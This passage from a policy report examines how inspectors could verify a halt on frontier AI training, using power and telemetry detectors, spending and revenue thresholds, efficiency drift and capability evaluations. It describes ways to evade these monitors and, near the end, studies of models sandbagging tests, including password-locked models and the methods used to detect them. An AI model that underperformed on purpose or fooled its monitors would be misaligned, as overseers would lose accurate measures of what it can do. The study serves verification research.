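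The lost speed directly measures the burden of evasion. At a 28% loss, a four-month run takes about five and a half months, or needs 39,000 chips instead of 28,000 to finish on time. At a 69% loss, it takes 13 months or needs 91,000 chips. A company racing its competitors might find either loss unacceptable, while a state with spare chips might accept it. The classifier caught every run that used the disguise that slowed training least. Diluted LoRA worked best, but it limits which parameters can change, so it suits someone modifying an existing model more than someone building a new one.

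The study leaves out several conditions that inspectors would face. It used one chip, whereas frontier training uses thousands that constantly exchange data. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a five-second recording of a larger model might not. The inference recordings covered prompt processing but not token-by-token answer generation, and that generation takes up much of the chip time in reinforcement learning.

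### An auditor's probe and the operator's own telemetry

Data-center operators already have a cheaper source of similar data. Nvidia chips have built-in software that reports readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several chips, even when the disguises were new to it.

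Attackers who could study the classifier itself were the hardest to detect, evading one version up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on some of these attacks, it detected between 43% and 87% of those not used in the retraining. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to keep their detector secret and update it often.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the provider controls the machines. It is much less reasonable when a state monitors a rival's data center, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings. As Gargiulo and Kulp note, the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari say a monitoring system would need tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to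 the inspectors and protected monitoring software.

An outside probe avoids this problem because the operator has to change the work itself to change the signal. But inspectors need physical access to install the probe, a way to detect tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. Using both the probe and the chip's own power readings would make forgery harder, since the two would have to match.

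### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate at once and then all exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Chips running inference aren't synchronized in this way.

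Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. The detector needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Of the eight disguises tested, only large variations in the amount of work per training step seriously impaired detection. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs after a day. In a test with a very small language model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

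The detector wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated day-long runs without a dominant training job. At that rate, 1,325 sites would produce about two false alarms a day, which would be manageable. Real sites could produce more, because some ordinary equipment and some kinds of inference also draw power in a regular rhythm. The rate comes from a model of data-center power that Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested against a real facility.

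An operator could also smooth the power reading by putting batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter. The storage would supply extra power during each burst of calculation and recharge during each pause. This would not slow training, but the equipment would cost money and waste some energy. Data centers may install it anyway, because grid operators want steadier loads. Inspectors could place a meter between the storage and the chips, but if the storage is inside the server racks, they would need access to the racks.

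## Spending and revenue

Chips, electricity and researchers cost money, so a large AI program usually leaves traces in financial accounts. Some AI laws already use monetary thresholds, and accountants and tax officials have long experience checking such figures. But the amount can vary greatly depending on the measure. A model's compute cost is the price of the chip time used to train it, while a company's yearly research spending also includes experiments, abandoned runs and salaries. Revenue is what customers pay the company, whether or not it trains any models.

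| Measure | What it tracks | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of one model | The size of a training run, multiplied by a price | The cloud company that sold the chip time, or an auditor with the developer's usage logs |
| Yearly spending on AI research | The scale of the whole research program | Financial auditors and tax authorities |
| Revenue | Commercial success | Financial auditors, tax authorities and the customers themselves |

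Revenue is the easiest of these indicators to verify, but it has the weakest connection to danger. A laboratory can train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a company with large sales may do no frontier training.

### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should single out large developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that legislators could count spending on compute alone.

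They argue mainly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, was far smaller than the leading models but beat many of them at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047. Developers can also run dozens of small models together as one system. A trigger based on the company covers all this work without anyone having to settle which operations count or where one model ends and the next begins. It also covers risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by staff.

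Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let a government with few AI experts focus on the five to ten American firms that matter most. It would also avoid giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as triggers that refer directly to those capabilities do.

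These are good arguments for a law meant mainly to gather information, but they are much weaker for a halt, because a company below the threshold could keep training. A developer that spent $900 million a year renting H100s at $3 an hour would get 300 million chip-hours, enough for almost four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization. To catch a developer that did only one such run, the threshold would have to be below $240 million.

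Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, they think regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about corporate restructuring, in which a developer might divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Courts already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation and "piercing the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for what their company does. They add that so few firms are at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt would be obvious.

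That seems right for a company that splits itself up, since the pieces still have the same owner. It is less convincing when several independent investors each pay for part of a project, or when the pieces are in countries whose courts don't cooperate. Counting spending by calendar year creates a simpler loophole, because a $1.6 billion project that runs from July to June can spend $800 million in each year. A rolling twelve-month total would close this loophole.

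### The money floors in California and New York

California and New York both tried a minimum compute cost before settling on revenue. Critics of California's SB 1047 had complained that as computing got cheaper, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover far more than frontier models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators responded by covering a model only if its compute also cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

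Its successor, SB 53, began with the operations threshold alone. In a July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that members added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. By September they had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that the committee says were made to address opponents' concerns.

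The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), therefore sets two levels of requirements. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish some basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. A developer must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and the state might then need another law.

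New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with floors based on compute cost. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that a frontier model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute cost, and that the developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes a lower floor of $5 million for a smaller model that was trained on a larger one and had similar capabilities.

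New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and adopts California's combination of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

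In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote, Hochul objected that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That does not explain why revenue would be a better measure than compute cost. Consistency with California is a more likely reason for the change, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it could make compliance easier for developers that operate in several states.

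The change also exempted some developers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points to companies that raise millions or billions from investors but sell little, and to Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues. The original spending floor had probably excluded few developers that the threshold on computing operations would have caught. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

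Revenue would be a very poor trigger for a halt. A developer could stay below the threshold by keeping its best model for internal use, which is easy to sustain if its investors are patient. Revenue would also trigger a halt late, since a start-up whose sales take off in 2026 does not become a large developer under either law until 2027. The two laws reserve their strictest duties for developers with both high revenue and a large training run, so a developer can escape those duties by avoiding either one.

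### One run at three prices

Compute cost is more closely connected to training, but the figure depends heavily on how a developer gets its chips. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 28,000 H100s over four months uses about 80 million chip-hours. The assumed prices are a published cloud rate of $3 per chip-hour, $50,000 to buy and install each chip with its share of the servers and networking, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

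| How the developer gets the chips | Calculation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rents them at the published price | 80 million hours × $3 | $240 million |
| Rents them from an affiliate at an internal price | 80 million hours × $1.20 | $96 million |
| Owns them | Four months of depreciation over a six-year life, plus electricity | $88 million |

The chips do the same work in each case, but only the developer paying the published price exceeds a $100 million threshold. The owner's cost depends on how long its accountants assume the chips will last. If they assume five years instead of six, the cost rises to $103 million and the run also exceeds the threshold.

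Companies can lower the figure in other ways. A chip owner might argue that the chips would otherwise have been idle and charge the run only for electricity, about $10 million. A cloud company might give a developer computing time in exchange for shares, which leaves no invoice. It might also sell the chip time at a discount and charge more for storage or technical support. If several projects share the same staff, data and machines, accountants have to divide the cost among the projects, and more than one division may be defensible. These methods take some accounting work but don't change the model, so the evasion cost is close to zero.

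An earlier print of the New York State Senate's RAISE bill sensibly defined compute cost using the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. Under that rule, all three developers would report $240 million, whatever they actually paid. Developers would still assess the average themselves, though, and published prices vary with the provider and contract length. A treaty body could remove that discretion by publishing one official price for each kind of chip.

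However, once the price is fixed, the cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a constant. The trigger would then measure compute in dollars, and the parties would also have to agree on the price. They would need to keep reviewing it, because the run in this example would fall below $100 million as soon as the official price dropped under $1.25 an hour.

Yearly research spending has the same problem on a larger scale. Buying the 28,000 chips would cost $1.4 billion, enough to cross Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold if purchases count in the year the company pays for them. If only depreciation counts, the chips add $233 million a year. Their sample clause refers only to money "spent", so a treaty would need to specify which accounting method applies.

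### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known argument over the cost of an AI model arose because people compared different measures. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American AI companies.

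The replies mostly concerned the company's total spending. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. Neither claim contradicts the $5.576 million, which covers one run on 2,048 chips. At the $50,000 per chip assumed above, buying and installing those chips alone would have cost about $100 million.

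Outsiders could check the smaller figure fairly well, because the chip-hours behind it fit the model's published size and training data. They had much less evidence for the larger figure, which depended on how many chips DeepSeek had, and there were no public audited accounts to confirm this. This is awkward for a halt, because the figure that is easier to check leaves out most of the research program.

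DeepSeek's figure also shows how much an assumed price can matter in law. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the original act's provision on distillation was meant to cover companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. The bill that passed set a $5 million floor, and V3 would have been just above it at a rental price of $2 an hour and below it at $1.79, so a difference of little more than 10% in the assumed price could have decided whether the provision applied.

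### Audited companies and state programs

A company with independent auditors can't easily hide its revenue. Customers have their own records of what they paid, and executives usually want to show investors high sales, even if they would like the company to look small to inspectors. Research spending is also hard to understate in countries that give tax relief for it, because a company that reports a high figure to the tax office and a low one to inspectors has to explain the difference.

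Ordinary accounts rarely separate frontier AI research from a technology company's other development work, so auditors would have to classify projects, which is also the hardest part of auditing research compute. Audits would also be slow. If a company finishes a four-month training run in April, its audited accounts for that year may not appear until the following spring.

Both state laws contain provisions that a treaty could borrow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered. New York requires large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or has done so in the past five years. These disclosures would help inspectors find affiliates,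 though publicly traded companies need only name owners of at least 50%.

A company that crosses the revenue threshold in either law only has to publish more documents, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Companies would have more reason to manipulate their revenue figures if crossing the threshold halted training, so it is not yet known how well either law's definitions would resist that manipulation.

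Spending and revenue are mostly unreliable indicators for a secret state program. A state-owned factory can supply chips at whatever price a ministry chooses, the army can pay the researchers, and a public power station may not charge for electricity. The program has no revenue, and its budget may be classified. New York's law does not apply to such a program, because the law defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organization.

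Inspectors could estimate the cost of a secret AI program by counting a state's chips and buildings and applying their own prices. The CIA used a similar method for Soviet defence spending. In 1976 it raised its estimate of the military's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had misjudged prices. Its estimate of the size of the forces barely changed. Inspectors could misjudge prices in the same way, and they would have to find the chips before they could price them.

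Payments are a more useful clue when the state has to buy abroad, because the foreign supplier and its bank have records that the state doesn't control. As with smuggled chips, though, investigators may piece these records together too late to stop a training run.

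## How rising efficiency weakens every input measure

The computation, chips, power and money needed to reach a given AI capability keep falling. Better algorithms reduce all four by requiring fewer operations. Better hardware reduces the chips, power and money needed for each operation but not the number of operations. A fixed limit on any of these inputs therefore allows more capability over time, and limits on chips, power or money weaken faster than limits on computation.

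### The arithmetic of drift

Let g be the factor by which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a fixed capability each year. Let h be the factor by which new chips increase the work done per watt. To keep catching the same capability after t years, the limits have to fall like this:

operations limit = original limit ÷ gᵗ

power limit = original limit ÷ (g × h)ᵗ

Suppose that g is 3 and h is 1.6. After three years, the operations limit has to be 27 times lower and the power limit about 110 times lower. For a spending limit, h is the factor by which computing power per dollar grows each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts this at about 1.3, so the spending limit would have to be about 59 times lower. Computing power per dollar may be growing faster than that. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as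 the P100 from 2016, which is growth of roughly 1.5 times a year.

Faster chips weaken a limit on the number of physical chips, but a limit measured in H100-equivalents already adjusts for speed, so only better algorithms weaken it.

The parties could stop hardware efficiency from rising by halting deliveries of new chips, because chips already in data centers do not become more efficient. Improvements in algorithms are harder to stop, because a new training method is knowledge and works on old chips.

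### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published figures. A 2024 study of pre-training estimated g at 3, the figure often quoted, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64.

One common way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them. There are usually only a few models to fit, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold. Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but then they have to make assumptions, such as that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time.

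*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and estimates yearly efficiency gains of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but calls this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks models that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model. Its weighted average implies that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months.

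Two recent estimates of how fast efficiency rises try to reconcile the evidence. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. That figure relies most heavily on the falling cost of running models, whereas a halt concerns the cost of training them. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better one for drafters to plan around, though the article warns that the number might change from day to day.

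Earlier sections used the example of a four-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 28,000 H100s. The table shows what the same capability might require three years later, if h stays at 1.6 and the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.3 a year.

| Value of g | Operations | H100-equivalents | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 28,000 | 28 MW | $240 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,500 | 850 kW | $14 million |
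| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 250 kW | $4 million |
| 10 | 10²³ FLOP | 28 | 7 kW | $110,000 |
| 50 | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than 1 | 55 W | $900 |

Even at g = 2, the site would draw far less than the 10 MW at which data centers become easy to recognize. At g = 10, the chips would fit in four ordinary servers.

Drafters could build in a safety margin by setting the limit ten times lower than they think necessary. That margin would last about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 50.

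### Whether a limit would slow the drift

The lower rows of the table are probably too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods at several scales. According to Epoch AI's account, replacing the older LSTM architecture with a modern transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the past decade's algorithmic gains seem to have come from this change and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms might have improved 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did.

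Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that some of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more effective as developers scaled up. If a halt froze the size of training runs, those extra gains would stop. A limit on operations might therefore slow the efficiency gains that weaken it.

How much it would help is disputed. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier-scale runs are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale would add little to the progress they measure. Epoch AI's article also notes that models improved over the preceding year with little growth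 in training compute, possibly because of better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below most estimates for large models, but even at that rate an operations limit would have to fall almost sevenfold in three years to stay equally strict. The study covered only pre-training and public methods, so it leaves out reasoning training and any methods the leading companies keep secret.

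AI systems could also speed up the search for better algorithms. Tadepalli modelled whether AI research could accelerate on its own while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. It did in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a halt would deliberately create.

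### Reasoning models and computation at answer time

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, weakened the link between pre-training operations and capability. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

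Epoch AI's capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reports that capability growth sped up by a factor of about two at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in 2024 at OpenAI and only in late 2025 at Anthropic. If reasoning training caused both changes, as nostalgebraist suspects, input measures can weaken in jumps when a developer adopts a new method. A treaty that lowered its limit by the same percentage every year would fall behind after each jump.

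A limit on pre-training loss would avoid some of this drift. Better algorithms and data lower the loss, so a loss limit would catch those gains however few operations they took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, publishes OpenAI's loss figures and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress, with companies agreeing not to pass a given level until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log perplexity, a standard form of loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Either larger runs or better methods could produce such a change, so the faster fall alone does not give a value for g.

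However, loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would have been on the same side of any loss limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and listed this among the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Lorica explains that companies held at a fixed loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

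A treaty can include reinforcement learning in its count of training operations, but it can't include the operations a model will later use to answer. Letting a model work longer on an answer can make it more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that laws in the United States, Europe and China were largely based on the assumption that developers would advance by scaling up pre-training, just as companies were turning to giving models more time to answer.

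Barnett suggests that the problem may be manageable if dangerous results take a lot of computation at answer time, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But this protection also weakens as the cost of achieving a given result falls. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed about threefold to algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

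### Is efficiency research a form of evasion?

Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress, and think the gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Regulators could lower it more slowly, or even raise it, if society adapts to a given capability or develops defences against it.

Relying on adaptation is reasonable for dangers such as software flaws, which defenders can use the same models to find and fix. But governments would adopt a halt because of dangers that nobody yet knows how to manage, so they could not rely on adaptation. Efficiency research would also be the cheapest lawful way around the limit. Its evasion cost may even be negative, because a better algorithm also saves a company money on its permitted work.

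Limiting compute would not be enough to stop algorithmic research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them under a cap of either eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Scher estimates that training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

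Some proposals therefore restrict the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would divide restricted research into controlled work, which inspectors monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, host, teach or publish. It would exempt AI for particular applications, such as medicine, if the work does not advance general abilities. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

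### The case for and against restricting it

The best argument for restrictions is that governments can lower a threshold or recall chips, but they can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

A ban might also work without catching everyone. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. If the work became a crime, most companies and investors would leave the field, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and software progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly gain would become about 1.26-fold, and an operations limit would have to fall only twofold in three years instead of a thousandfold. Scher calls the guess speculative, but a ban that achieved even half of that slowdown would keep a limit effective for much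 longer.

The main objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Scher lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, resident auditors and automated code reviews, but several are not ready to use. A state may refuse inspectors access to classified research for the same reasons it keeps them out of military data centers. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret program would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and would no longer have to recruit well-known scientists whose absence others might notice.

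Restrictions could also do serious harm. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that makes training cheaper may also make a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper to run. If most efficiency gains come from data, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a ban on new algorithms would not cover them, and a wider ban would affect people who filter text or write practice problems. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that few governments try to monitor algorithmic research, largely because of concerns about innovation and their own capacity for oversight.

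For a halt of a few months, these drawbacks look hard to justify, since a safety margin in the limit could absorb most of the drift. A halt of several years probably needs some restriction, even if the parties also lower the threshold on a schedule. The restriction would be least intrusive at the large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Scher proposes that inspectors, or their software, review the code of each training run there and reject any that uses a new method relevant to frontier AI. Researchers could still have forbidden ideas and test them on eight chips, but they could not use the largest machines to turn them into a frontier model. The review would not cover a hidden data center, where a state could combine the new methods with undeclared chips.

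## Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, which is much closer to the danger itself than chip counts or power use. A limit on capability also holds when training takes less computation. A treaty banning models that can take over a defended computer network on their own would apply whether training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. But unlike a chip count, an evaluation's result depends on how the model answers, and a model can answer worse than it is able to, including because its developer trained it to.

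### How a test score becomes a trigger

A developer who wants a low result can interfere at every step of a capability evaluation. Evaluators first choose tasks that represent the dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They then obtain a version of the model and try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. This may mean giving the model tools, more time, better instructions or extra training. Finally, they score the attempts and compare the result with a threshold, such as success in half of all attempts.

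| Step | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Press for tasks that are too hard or too far from the real danger |
| Choosing the version | Submit an early or weakened copy |
| Choosing the date | Delay testing until the model has already been in internal use for months |
| Eliciting performance | Restrict time, tools, attempts or fine-tuning |
| Scoring | Argue for a strict definition of success or a high pass rate |

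Even in honest evaluations, the choice of test can change the result. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none of those rated Elite. The same model beat the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A treaty would therefore have stopped the model if it defined its line by the institute's network, but not if it used Irregular's Elite challenges.

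The version of the model tested also matters. *The Last Ones*, an earlier simulated network from the AI Security Institute, has 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. If the threshold had been success in half of all attempts, the two checkpoints would have fallen on opposite sides of it. Luck could explain a gap of that size in so few attempts. Testing with few attempts can also miss a real capability, since a model that fails 12 times in a row may still have a success rate of about one in five, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

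### Why a halt reverses the incentives

A developer selling a model mostly wants high scores, which attract customers and investors, so evaluators have learned to watch for inflated results, such as those from a model that saw the test questions in training. But a developer facing a halt wants a low score on the same test, and this caution then works in its favour. An evaluator who dismisses one surprising success as a fluke may be discarding the only result that shows the model's real ability.

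Selling a model makes it somewhat harder for a company to understate what the model can do. If the company reports that its model can't do a week's programming unaided, and customers then see it do so, the discrepancy is public. To avoid this, the company would have to sell a weakened model and lose business to rivals, which would be expensive. Inspectors can also check that the public service runs the model they tested. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared answers from 16 online services with stored answers to the same 500 questions, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them.

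This protection is weakest for the abilities that matter most to a decision to halt. Public models usually refuse to help with serious cyberattacks, so customers can't tell whether the models are capable of helping. Customers also have no access to models that a company keeps for its own research, so a developer could report a modest score for its strongest model and still use it to build the next one.

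Some people inside the company would know about the manipulation, so whistleblower protection would help. Inspectors could also compare the model's score with logs of its work. If the model has been writing most of the company's research code, a poor result on a programming test needs an explanation. These checks may not work in a state laboratory, where the evader may control both the staff and the logs.

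### Detecting deliberate underperformance

According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AI Security Institute had found by December 2025 that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Prompted sandbagging alone is a problem for a treaty.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that resembles the inspection of a dishonest developer. One team prepared five models. Two had been trained to do worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the question. The other three had no such training but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the underperforming models, using transcripts, varied prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified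 only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. After fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task, both underperforming models returned to their full scores. Some models that had not been underperforming also improved, which is why the method produced false accusations. But inspectors enforcing a halt don't need to prove cheating, because the treaty could count the score a model reaches after they fine-tune it. A model that needs only one example to reach the treaty's threshold very probably had the ability already, and is dangerous whether or not it did.

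This remedy may not work in the hardest cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back for other reasons, and all their tests had clear right answers. Training on examples from other kinds of task also did not work. In the contest, a stronger model supplied the examples. Inspectors testing a frontier model may have no stronger model to use, and they would struggle to write a perfect example of a 15-hour network attack themselves.

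Statistical analysis of the answers has produced far better detection rates, though against a much weaker adversary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on a safety benchmark, either on every question or only on some. Their first test looked for answer patterns that were improbable for a model of that overall level, such as failures on easy questions alongside success on hard ones. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, this test caught 90% of the models that changed their behaviour on one topic and 97% of those that changed it when a trigger phrase appeared. It caught only 35% of those that changed it on every question, because a consistently altered model looks like a different but ordinary one. A second test, which compared each model's score with its own earlier score, caught 84% of that group, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of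 each kind.

A new frontier model has no genuine earlier score to compare with. The experiment also measured excessive caution rather than hidden skill, and none of the models had been trained to defeat the tests. The opposing side in Taylor and colleagues' study did try to defeat the detectors, so that study's discouraging result is the better guide to a hostile developer. The statistical tests would still be worth running, because they take few resources and would catch a careless developer.

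Another method for detecting deliberate underperformance comes from neuropsychology. Someone who guesses on a four-option test gets about 25% right, so a patient who scores far below that probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions, guessing would produce 17 or fewer correct answers less than 5% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to do badly. The method failed to expose them because they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The method would be of limited use under a halt anyway, because a developer only has to keep the model's score below the threshold, which would normally be far above chance.

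Inspectors could also test whether a model tends to hold back when the stakes appear high. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers harmless questions, then sees the ones it got right again with a note saying that they test for a dangerous capability, to check whether it now gets them wrong. Inspectors would also need to repeat those questions without the note, since a model that answers somewhat randomly will miss a few the second time even if it is doing its best. A bad result would show that the model can't be trusted on the real test, but it would not reveal the true score.

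### Models that recognize a test

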